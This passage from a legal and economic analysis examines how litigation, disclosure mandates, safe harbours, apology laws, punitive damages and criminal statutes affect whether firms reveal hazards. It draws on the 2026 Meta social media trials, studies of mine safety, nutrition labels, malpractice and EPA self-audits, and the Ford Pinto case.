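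The other Californian ruling, from a state court in Los Angeles, matters most for firms deciding whether to investigate a hazard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote it in support of Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The ruling protects legal advice about the direction of a client's future research and about whether to publish the findings, provided that nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs can tell a jury that a company dropped a study, but they cannot find out whether its lawyers told it to. The two groups argue that companies could not otherwise get honest advice, and that lawyers routinely warn employees against careless wording that an opponent could exploit. Their point about careless wording is fair, but a study that lawyers stop before it begins leaves no earlier version for a court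 to compare, and the resulting ignorance is the kind that worries Wagner.

### How the 2026 trials ended

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury, the first to decide a young user's claim, found Meta and YouTube liable for failing to warn of the risks of using their platforms. It awarded $3m in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1m against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). It says that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app. In May, the companies paid a combined $27m to settle the first school district case due to go to trial (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*). In October, Meta also settled with the plaintiff in the second Los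 Angeles case, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

State governments obtained far more. In New Mexico, the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, which came to $375m. In August, the judge added $567m, mostly for treatment services, as Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports. Meta has said it will appeal. (New Mexico's separate $25bn penalty against Meta, the subject of PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), was for deceiving users about privacy.)

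Later that month, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly all the states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1bn. About $12bn is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the trial produced no finding about what it knew or hid. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal documents, but the states will probably have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

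The states won these sums without tracing any particular child's illness to Instagram, because consumer protection law let them seek a penalty for each deception. They thus avoided the proof of causation that Wagner sees as the main obstacle for victims. In New Mexico, the jury in effect penalized Meta for the silence itself. The states still needed evidence of what Meta knew, and the privacy group EPIC notes that their claims relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, obtained through discovery. A rival that had never surveyed its teenage users would have had fewer such documents to hand over. Other companies may therefore respond to the states' success by being honest about what they find, or by doing less research.

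### Cases that never reach court

These histories, and others like that of the Ford Pinto, don't show that firms usually hide hazards or that they are usually penalized for it, because the firms that end up in court are an unrepresentative selection. When a firm conceals a hazard and nobody traces the harm, there is no lawsuit and no archive. Lawsuits are also rare when a firm quietly fixes a hazard before it hurts many people.

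Suppose 1,000 firms each find a serious hazard, and 600 fix it while 400 stay silent. Victims trace the harm to 20% of the silent firms, so 80 of them are sued, as are 12 of the firms that fixed the hazard. Someone who studied only these 92 court cases would find that 87% of the firms had concealed a hazard, although the true share was 40%. Every silent firm in the records would have been sued, although 320 of the 400 never were. Court records would therefore exaggerate how often firms conceal hazards and how often they are sued for it, making concealment look less profitable than it is.

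Secret settlements hide more cases. GM's settlement with the Meltons would have stayed hidden if the recall had not followed. In the cases that remain, a large company may produce millions of pages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers pick the most damaging. Engineers also write worried memos about products that turn out to be safe, but nobody has a reason to look for those memos. A memo that looks like proof after a disaster that the company knew of the danger may have been one of hundreds of warnings a manager received, most of them false alarms.

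## Statistical studies of required and protected disclosure

Court records cover only firms that were sued, but a statistical study can cover every firm subject to a rule. It can compare them with firms outside the rule, or with the same firms before the rule began. Researchers have studied laws that require firms to publish what they know and policies that protect people who volunteer bad news, for instance by waiving a fine or barring the use of an apology as evidence.

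### Mine safety records

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator, to list injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports (Chicago Booth, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*). *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC.

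The law only brought safety records that were already public to investors' attention, but citations and injuries still fell at the mines it covered, relative to other mines. In a conference draft, Christensen and colleagues estimated both declines at about 11%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that a later working paper, covering 151 mine owners, found declines of 11% in citations per hour of inspection and 13% in injuries.

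Labour productivity fell too, which suggests that some of the extra safety came from working more slowly. Christensen and colleagues think these changes probably happened because investors became more aware of safety, since share prices and mutual funds' holdings responded to the disclosures. If so, a firm that publishes its hazards can come under pressure from investors who are neither its customers nor its victims.

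The main weakness is that nobody assigned mines to the two groups at random. Companies that report to the SEC tend to be larger, and anything else that made large companies more careful in those years would look like an effect of the law. Mines might also have reported fewer injuries without having fewer. But citations, which government inspectors write, fell by about as much.

The mining rule names the facts a company must publish. The SEC's general rule on risks leaves more to the company's judgment, requiring it to disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied the disclosure of AI risks under this general rule by matching 1,901 incidents of harm caused by AI systems with the filings of the companies that provided or used those systems. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type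 of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies' filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

These figures don't show that the companies broke the law, since a harm to strangers may never matter to investors. They probably overstate how much the companies disclosed, because Allmendinger and colleagues counted even a vague sentence about AI in general as disclosure if it fitted the type of harm. The study has no comparison group without the rule, so it describes what companies disclose but not how the rule changed their behaviour.

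### Nutrition labels

Nutrition labels were optional for American food companies until 1994, when a federal law made them compulsory on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used labels and supermarket scanner data to compare the salad dressing market before and after the change.

Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing carried a label but most of the fattier ones did not, so unravelling was only partial. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, and shoppers could not easily tell a moderately fatty one from the fattiest. When the law required labels on all dressings, sales of the fattiest fell significantly. The Oklahoma Cooperative Extension Service's *A Market Evaluation of Salad Dressings*, which relies on a university news report, puts the loss at roughly 5%.

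If unravelling had been complete, shoppers would have assumed the worst about any bottle without a label, and the highest-fat dressings would not have lost customers because of the law. The usual obstacles to unravelling do not easily explain why it was incomplete. Labels were cheap, and shoppers had no reason to think that a manufacturer that left them off lacked the information, since a manufacturer knows its own recipe. Many shoppers probably drew no conclusion from a missing label, like the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

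Mathios, however, studied one product over a few years, and a growing dislike of fat would have hurt sales of the fattest dressings even without the law. Fat in salad dressing is also a mild hazard that many people accept knowingly, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how buyers would respond to news of a dangerous drug or a faulty car.

### Admitting medical errors

In Ben-Shahar's model, a firm that admits a hazard faces more claims, and many hospitals have kept quiet about their mistakes for this reason. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when its own investigation found that an error had harmed a patient. If it found no error, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

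Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

| University of Michigan Health System | Before the programme | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
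| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Most of the improvement was in lawsuits. Neither the number nor the cost of claims that patients settled without suing fell by a statistically significant amount.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison hospital. Michigan had restricted malpractice suits in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. Kachalia and colleagues offer some evidence that the programme itself helped. The health system's actuaries had used its earlier experience to forecast a stable rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower. But a forecast is much weaker evidence than a comparison hospital would be, and some of the researchers worked for the health system, one of them in its risk management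 department.

Paid claims may have fallen because safer care injured fewer patients, or because an honest explanation satisfied some patients who would otherwise have sued. They may also have fallen because the hospital, which investigated itself, found no error in cases where an outsider would have. Kachalia and colleagues could not separate these possibilities, nor could they tell which claims began with a patient and which with the hospital's own disclosure.

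*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) included the comparison group that the earlier study lacked. According to PSNet's summary, it matched four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that had none. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were better at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not worsen at any of them. With so few hospitals, the study might have missed a modest rise in costs. Its more cautious result is probably closer to the truth than Michigan's, and it still contradicts the fear that disclosure ruins a hospital.

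The evidence from hospitals does not contradict Ben-Shahar's account of recalls. A medical error usually harms one patient, who already knows that she got worse in hospital, and admitting the error to her does not inform anyone else. A recall alerts every past customer at once, including thousands who had never connected an illness with the product. Hospitals also have advantages that few manufacturers share. Michigan's hospital employs most of its doctors, owns its insurer and settles claims in its own name, so a doctor who admits a mistake is seldom listed in the national database of malpractice payments.

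Hospitals have been slow to adopt disclosure. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that 25 years of effort have shown how hard it is to make disclosure reliable, partly because people who make mistakes hope the matter will be forgotten.

### Apology laws

Most American states have tried a cheaper approach, an apology law, which stops a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice suit. Supporters expect doctors to apologise more often as a result, and patients who receive an apology to be less angry and less likely to sue. These laws resemble the evidence rule that Ben-Shahar considered for recalls, and his doubt about that rule applies to them too, because the patient has still heard the apology even if the court disregards it.

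*Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) found early evidence in favour of apology laws. States passed these laws in different years, so the paper used a national database of malpractice payments to compare the change in states that had just adopted one with the change over the same period in states that had not. For the most severe injuries, claims settled 19% to 20% faster under an apology law, and payments were $58,000 to $73,000 lower. The number of paid claims for insignificant injuries fell by 16% to 18%. The number of severe cases closed rose, which Ho and Liu attribute to faster settlement rather than extra claims.

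Their database contains only claims that ended in a payment, so it omits every patient who sued and got nothing. It also ends in 2009, soon after many states passed their laws, when slow cases were still open.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) obtained fuller records from a national malpractice insurer, including claims that brought the patient no money. The records covered eight years and about 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, apology laws made no substantial difference. For the others, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. According to the university's announcement, carried by Newswise, the number of claims against non-surgeons did not change, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit and payments more than doubled.

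The researchers explain the difference by what patients already know. A patient with a sponge left inside her can tell that the surgeon made a mistake without hearing an apology, but one whose illness slowly worsens may put it down to bad luck until her doctor says sorry. In terms of the $4m example, an apology adds little to a doctor's expected liability when the harm is already likely to be traced to the doctor, and a great deal when it is not.

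That explanation fits the economic models well, but it is based on a small sample. The insurer covered about 9,000 doctors, of whom roughly 4%, or about 360, faced a claim. Dividing those doctors between surgeons and non-surgeons, and between states with and without a law, leaves groups small enough that a few large payments could change the average substantially.

Two further studies reach similar conclusions. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020) finds that apology laws raise doctors' insurance premiums by 10% to 16%, or about $5,000 a year for a surgeon, whereas Ho and Liu had found almost no significant effect on premiums. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2018) examines records of 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks and finds no sign that the laws reduce defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid lawsuits. Patients stayed in hospital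 slightly longer under the laws.

The later evidence leans against the laws, though McMichael contributed to all of it and a check by other researchers would help. Studies on both sides share a weakness, because none of them observed the apologies. Ho and Liu assume that doctors apologised more once the law protected them. If doctors did not, the studies are measuring something other than the effect of apologies.

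Michigan's admissions went well and legal protection for apologies did not, perhaps because Michigan also investigated each case and offered money. A patient who hears an apology but receives no offer has learned that she may have a claim, and she can still collect only by suing. The narrow scope of most of the laws seems a less likely explanation. Most protect only expressions of sympathy, so doctors still have reason to avoid explaining what happened, but Ho and Liu found no detectable difference between states that protect admissions of fault and states that protect only sympathy.

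### Environmental self-audits

A company that checks its own factories for breaches of environmental law creates evidence against itself. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) showed in a model that conventional penalties can therefore lead firms to investigate too little. Some states responded by keeping audit documents out of court. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead introduced a safe harbour in 1995.

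The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the company. The agency cancels the whole gravity part if the company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and cooperates. A company without a regular audit programme can still get 75% off the gravity part. Neither discount is available for repeated violations, or for any violation that has caused or may cause serious harm.

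By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported violations under the policy, and the EPA called its use widespread. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 of these cases, containing about 3,400 violations, with the cases that the EPA had brought in the ordinary way between 1994 and 1999. Failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations, but only 17% of those the EPA found itself. The average fine for a self-reported violation, before any discount, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in the cases it took to court.

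The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. Of these, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The EPA's own cases are an imperfect basis for comparison, because inspectors choose where to look. If they concentrate on emissions, most of their cases will involve emissions even if missing paperwork is more common. A few big companies also skew the self-reported violations, over 40% of which came from three cases. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* partly addresses both problems by counting companies instead of violations. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others caught breaking environmental law in the same period. It too found that companies used the policy more for failures to meet reporting requirements than for serious breaches, and that large companies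 used it more than small ones. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to come forward. Its comparison group leaves out companies that broke the law and were never caught, and their failure to disclose matters most.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the discount may explain why companies confess to trivial violations and keep quiet about serious ones. Let *F* be the total fine, *x* the share of it that disclosure cancels, and *p* the chance that the EPA discovers the violation without help. A company that reports pays *F(1 − x)*. A silent one expects to pay *pF*. It therefore reports only if

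*x > 1 − p*

Whether a company gains by reporting a violation depends on the share of the fine that disclosure would cancel, not on the fine's size. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the company gains only if disclosure would cancel more than 80% of the fine. Disclosure can cancel the part meant as punishment, but not the part that recovers what the company saved through the violation. Missing paperwork saves a company very little money, so nearly all of the fine is punishment. Excess pollution may save it the price of a new filter, which disclosure would not cancel.

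| | Missing paperwork | Excess pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Total fine | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Part that disclosure cancels | $98,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of reporting | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected cost of silence | $20,000 | $200,000 |

GTE's case fits this pattern. By disclosing, it avoided $2.38m and had to pay $52,264. Pfaff and Sanchirico had figures for seven other cases, and in five of them the savings part was also 2% or less of the fine. They accept that these are too few cases to be conclusive.

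Companies have several other reasons to report missing forms rather than illegal emissions. A neighbour harmed by emissions may be able to sue a company that reports them, but usually nobody can sue over a form that the company has since filed. Emissions may also cost more to detect than missing forms, and the EPA excludes violations that may cause serious harm from the discount. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some companies may report minor violations to please regulators and distract them from major ones, but have no direct evidence of this.

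Whatever the causes, a count of disclosures is a poor measure of a safe harbour's success. The safe harbours proposed for AI developers could fill up with minor findings in the same way. Pfaff and Sanchirico would drop the requirement to disclose. Instead, the regulator would reduce a company's fine to the extent that the company's own audit had helped the regulator detect the violation. A company would then lose nothing by investigating, even if it fixed the problem and told nobody. This would encourage firms to find and fix hazards, but it would not alert people who had already been harmed.

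### Does a duty to disclose reduce testing?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms may test less if they must publish whatever they find. None of these studies measures that effect, and the two laws that forced disclosure are very unlikely to have produced it. Mine injuries happen whether or not the owner looks for them, and inspectors write the citations. A food company can cheaply measure the fat in its dressing, and probably knew the amount already. Such laws are the easiest to defend because firms cannot escape them by staying ignorant. A rule requiring a chemical company to publish its long-term toxicity studies would give it more reason not to run them.

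The research on self-audits addresses the question more directly, but Pfaff and Sanchirico had no record of audits that companies kept to themselves. They therefore could not tell whether the EPA's policy led companies to audit more or only to disclose more.

The nearest thing to a measurement of whether disclosure discourages people from looking for risks comes from a hospital programme in Michigan. Kachalia and colleagues report that staff told the hospital's risk managers about 2,660 incidents in the year before the programme began and 15,650 in the 2008 financial year. Reports rose almost sixfold even though staff knew that the hospital would pass its findings on to patients, which might have discouraged them. However, reporting had already been climbing steeply since 1998, and the hospital was also working on patient safety in other ways. Telling a manager about a mistake is also different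 from paying for a study that might reveal one. Finally, the hospital chose its policy and protected its doctors from most of the consequences, whereas a legal duty to publish would not by itself protect them.

The effect of required disclosure is hard to measure. If a law requires firms to publish bad results and the number of bad results then falls, products may have become safer or firms may have avoided testing. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many tests firms ran before and after the law, including unpublished ones.

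## Punitive damages and the law of fraudulent concealment

Safe harbours reduce the liability a firm faces for disclosing a risk, and the law can also penalise firms for concealing one. American courts can order a firm that hid a danger to pay punitive damages, treat the concealment as a wrong in itself, or let victims sue after the usual deadline. California can also imprison managers who hide a serious danger.

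### What a victim must prove

Punitive damages are harder to win than compensation under strict liability. California's Civil Code allows them only for "oppression, fraud, or malice". The plaintiff must now prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the rest of a civil case requires.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court held that malice includes "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury to others, even without a wish to hurt anyone. The plaintiff must show that the firm knew the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. The plaintiff must also connect this state of mind to someone with authority over company policy. A junior engineer's memo warning of a danger therefore proves little unless it reached such a person.

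Fraud, in this statute, includes deliberately concealing an important fact in order to injure people or deprive them of their rights. Victims can also sue for fraudulent concealment as a separate wrong. In California, they must prove that:

- the firm knew an important fact and had a duty to disclose it;
- it concealed the fact, intending to deceive them;
- they did not know the fact, and would have acted differently if they had;
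- they suffered harm as a result.

Proving a duty to disclose is often the main obstacle to a concealment claim, because a firm has no general duty to tell the public what it knows. A duty can arise if the firm alone has access to a fact, actively hides it, or tells a half-truth, but the firm usually owes that duty only to people it has dealt with. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017), a California appeals court rejected a concealment claim against the maker of a cooling device because the injured patient had obtained the device through her doctor. Bystanders have an even weaker claim and usually have to rely on others, such as failure to warn.

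The rule on half-truths is awkward because a firm that publishes only its good test results may have a duty to tell its customers about the bad ones, while a firm that publishes nothing may have no such duty.

Concealment can also extend the time to sue. Californians normally have two years to sue over a personal injury, starting when they suspect, or reasonably should suspect, that wrongdoing caused it. If a firm's deceit kept a victim from discovering her claim, the time during which she could not reasonably have discovered it does not count toward the two years.

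Suppose victims in the $4m hazard example have a 20% chance of tracing the harm before the deadline and a further 10% chance afterwards. Extending the deadline raises the expected cost of silence from $0.8m to $1.2m, more than the $1m fix. The extension deters less if the claims arrive decades later, as they did with asbestos. Some laws also set a final cut-off that runs from the date of sale, whatever the victim knew. The federal cut-off for makers of small aircraft is 18 years, but a manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly concealed safety information that it had to give the aviation regulator.

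### Dividing harm by the tracing probability

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Their rule for the size of the award is the multiplier from Shavell's textbook. With *h* for the harm, *q* for the tracing probability and *D* for total damages, it is

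*D = h/q*

Compensation accounts for *h* of this sum, so the punitive part is *h(1 − q)/q*. In the $4m example, $16m of the $20m award is punitive, and the firm chooses the fix. If tracing is certain, the punitive part is zero. Any punitive damages would then lead the firm to spend too much on precautions and charge its customers for them.

The formula does not depend on how badly the firm behaved. Calandrillo (2012) therefore argues that courts should award punitive damages against a firm that has escaped liability in the past, even by luck, and should not impose enormous awards merely because its conduct was offensive. American courts generally do the reverse and require knowledge or something close to it.

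That requirement matters for the firm that had already caused $6m of harm when it discovered the hazard. A recall, which raises the tracing probability to 90%, would cost this firm $6.4m in all. The firm did not know of the danger when it caused the first $6m of harm, so courts can multiply damages only for the $4m of harm after the discovery. If the multiple is *m*, silence costs, in millions of dollars,

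*0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × m × 4 = 1.2 + 0.8m*

Punitive damages of five times the harm bring the cost of silence to $5.2 million, so the firm still stays silent. A recall becomes cheaper only when the multiple exceeds 6.5. If the probability of tracing the harm to a silent firm falls to 5%, the cost of silence in millions of dollars is *0.3 + 0.2m*, where *m* is the multiple, and the multiple has to exceed 30.5.

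| | Multiple from the formula | Multiple above which the firm acts | Punitive damages per $1 of compensation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past harm, 20% tracing | 5 | 1.25 | $0.25 |
| No past harm, 5% tracing | 20 | 5 | $4.00 |
| $6m of past harm, 20% tracing | 5 | 6.5 | $5.50 |
| $6m of past harm, 5% tracing | 20 | 30.5 | $29.50 |

Without past harm, the firm acts even when damages are well below the formula's level, because the fix costs only a quarter of the harm it prevents. Damages at the formula's level are too low to make the firm act if there has been past harm. They make it pay in full for future harm, but a recall also exposes it to an extra $4.2m or more in damages for past harm.

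Courts could solve this by dividing all damages, including those for past harm, by the tracing probability that applied to the firm. The firm would then expect to pay $10m if it stayed silent and $7m if it recalled the product ($6m in damages and $1m for the recall), so it would choose the recall. But it would be paying punitive damages for harm it had not known it was causing, which the usual legal test does not allow.

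The formula also assumes that one victim's successful suit does not help the others. If the first verdict alerted the other victims and raised each one's chance of tracing her loss to the firm to 90%, awarding each victim five times her loss would make the firm pay 4.5 times the harm. To avoid this, a court would have to reduce later awards or account for them when setting the first.

### The Supreme Court's limit

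The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Due Process Clause. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before sale without telling him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4m in punitive damages, after hearing that BMW had sold about 1,000 repainted cars as new. The $4m award is close to what Polinsky and Shavell's formula would give if one buyer in a thousand discovered the truth. Alabama's highest court halved the award, and the US Supreme Court found even $2m grossly excessive, partly because Alabama could not punish BMW for sales in other states that were lawful there.

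The US Supreme Court became more specific in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). The insurer State Farm had refused to settle a claim against its customer Curtis Campbell, which left him facing a judgment far above his policy limit. Utah's highest court approved $1m in compensation and $145m in punitive damages, partly on the grounds that State Farm's conduct was so well hidden that the company would be punished in at most one case in 50,000.

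The US Supreme Court overturned the award, saying that this argument had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, and that four to one might be close to the limit. Where compensation is substantial, it said, the limit might be one to one. But it repeated an earlier remark that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect.

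A ratio of nine to one means total damages of ten times the harm, so damages within that limit can match the formula only if the tracing probability is at least 10%. Of the four firms in the table, the limit clearly protects only the last, which would need a ratio of nearly 30 to one. The third would need more than 5.5 to one, which is in single digits but above the four to one that the court thought close to the constitutional line. The limit is therefore most likely to weaken deterrence when a firm has many past victims and has hidden the hazard well.

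Calandrillo calls the limit arbitrary. But the court was mainly concerned with fairness to the defendant, including fair notice of the penalty, and a formula based on a jury's guess at the tracing probability gives a firm little notice. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case, although it may consider their injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. This is another problem for the multiplier, which is meant to charge the firm for victims who never sue.

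### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car that had braked from about 50 miles per hour hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. According to the opinion in *Grimshaw*, Ford's tests had shown that the tank could leak after an impact at 21 miles per hour. Several improvements would each have cost between $1.80 and $10 per car. A set of improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a collision with a car of the same kind at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that senior managers had known of the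 danger and gone ahead with production to save money.

The jury also saw a financial review that managers discussed in April 1971. It recommended delaying protective liners for fuel tanks until 1976, which would save $10.9m. The review covered most of Ford's range and concerned later model years, so it was better evidence of how managers weighed safety against cost than of what they decided about Gray's car.

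The jury awarded Grimshaw $125m in punitive damages, about 44 times his compensation. The trial judge cut this to $3.5m, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award. It was about 1.4 times the compensation Ford owed him and less than 0.05% of Ford's net worth. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the jury's figure would be right if Ford had a 2% chance of having to pay for such an injury, and the judge's figure would be right if the chance were 42%. Neither the judge nor the appeals court tried to estimate that chance.

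The appeals court did share some of the economists' reasoning. It observed that a manufacturer may profit more by treating compensation as a cost of doing business than by fixing a defect, and that punitive damages give victims a reason to sue and help them recover the expense. The first plaintiffs to uncover a company's misconduct make later cases easier, so large awards can raise the tracing probability as well as the penalty.

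Many people remember the case for a different document, a cost-benefit memo by two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced its main calculation. The memo estimated that a design change would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5m. The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137m in total.

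The calculation was about fuel leaking when a vehicle rolls over, not when another car hits it from behind. According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of product lawsuits, the law professor Gary Schwartz found in 1991 that the memo concerned American cars in general, not the Pinto or Ford's products specifically. Ford prepared it in 1973, after the crash that injured Grimshaw, to argue against a proposed federal rule, and took the value of a life from the regulator's figures. The judge excluded the memo from evidence, so it did not influence the jury.

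The memo shows that Ford was willing to weigh deaths against costs in dollars when arguing about safety rules. Its conclusion depended heavily on the value assigned to a life, since the change would have been worthwhile if each death prevented were valued at about $690,000. But the memo is not evidence that Ford calculated how many Pinto drivers would burn and decided to let them. The evidence that Ford knew of the Pinto's weakness came from the crash tests and Copp.

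The Pinto was probably not an unusually deadly car overall, but a car with ordinary overall safety can still have a defect that is cheap to fix. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) reports figures that Schwartz had collected. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars generally. In fires after rear-end collisions, however, the Pinto's death rate between 1975 and 1980 was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. This second comparison is rough because the other cars' rate is lowered by the Volkswagen Beetle, whose fuel tank was not at the back, and the Pinto's rate is lowered by improvements Ford made to later models.

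### Prosecuting companies and managers

Ford recalled the Pinto in June 1978, when the federal regulator was preparing to order a recall. Before replacement parts were ready, three young women in Indiana died when a van hit their Pinto from behind. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, which carried a maximum fine of $30,000. In March 1980, a jury found the company not guilty of failing to warn owners or offer repairs before the crash, according to the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group. The group notes that the judge had excluded some of the government's crash tests.

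California later made it a crime for companies and their managers to hide certain dangers. Section 387 of the Penal Code, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, covers a "serious concealed danger", meaning one that creates a substantial probability of death or serious injury and is not readily apparent to the people exposed to it. Companies and managers with actual knowledge of such a danger have 15 days to report it in writing to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, and to warn affected employees. They must do both immediately if there is an imminent risk of serious injury or death.

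A manager who knowingly fails to do so faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $25,000, and a company can be fined up to $1m. A manager here includes someone with management authority and significant responsibility for safety, research or testing. Actual knowledge means having information that would convince a reasonable person in the manager's position, so a firm cannot easily escape liability by saying that its managers did not believe the evidence.

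In the $4m example, if prosecutors could convict the firm only when someone traced the harm, a $1m fine would add at most $0.2m to the expected cost of silence. A $0.2m increase would make silence cost the same as the fix. The threat of prison may matter more, because the manager would serve the sentence even though silence saves the company money. Prison also deters managers of a company too poor to pay damages.

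The statute requires a warning to employees but not to customers. Cal/OSHA must forward reports to whichever agency regulates the danger, and its policy, *Corporate Criminal Liability Act* (1991), directs staff to keep records of them. A firm that removes the hazard within the time allowed generally does not have to report it, so people the firm has already hurt may never find out about the hazard.

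It would probably cover few dangers from AI. Its definition of a product includes services and intangible goods, but the danger must fall under the authority of a listed agency, and those agencies regulate matters such as medicines, cars, consumer products and workplaces. A defect in a self-driving car could qualify, but a chatbot's ability to help someone make a weapon probably would not.

### Punishing knowledge

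Ford's crash tests helped Grimshaw win punitive damages. Taylor (1993), in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, argues that the knowledge requirement therefore discourages testing.

In his example, tests cost a firm 10 and have a 25% chance of reducing accident costs from 300 to 100, which saves the firm 50 on average. But they also create documents that raise the chance of a punitive award of 100 from zero to 50%. The firm therefore expects to save 50 but lose 60, 10 on the tests and 50 in punitive damages, so it does not test, although testing would have produced a net gain of 40 for society.

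The example assumes that courts are as likely to punish a firm that acts sensibly on its test results as one that ignores them. If courts punished only firms that found a worthwhile fix and refused to make it, a firm that tested and made the fix would keep the whole gain of 40. The objection is therefore strongest if real juries behave like Viscusi's mock jurors, who punished companies for analysing a risk even when the analysis was sound.

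Judges do not always allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that knew of a danger. Taylor cites an Illinois case about exploding shotguns in which the manufacturer knew of 94 earlier accidents. The court refused punitive damages, noting that the accidents were very few compared with the more than three million barrels the company had made.

Taylor's remedy is a privilege that would keep a firm's safety research out of evidence when victims seek punitive damages. It would protect firms that concealed their test results as well as those that used them to fix their products. In a case like Grimshaw's, the privilege could remove the main proof that the company knew about the danger.

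Courts can instead punish firms for choosing not to know. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Courts have sometimes reached a similar result in product cases. Taylor lists several in which inadequate testing helped justify punitive damages, including one against American Motors, which had advertised a jeep for driving on steep hills without testing whether its roll bar was safe.

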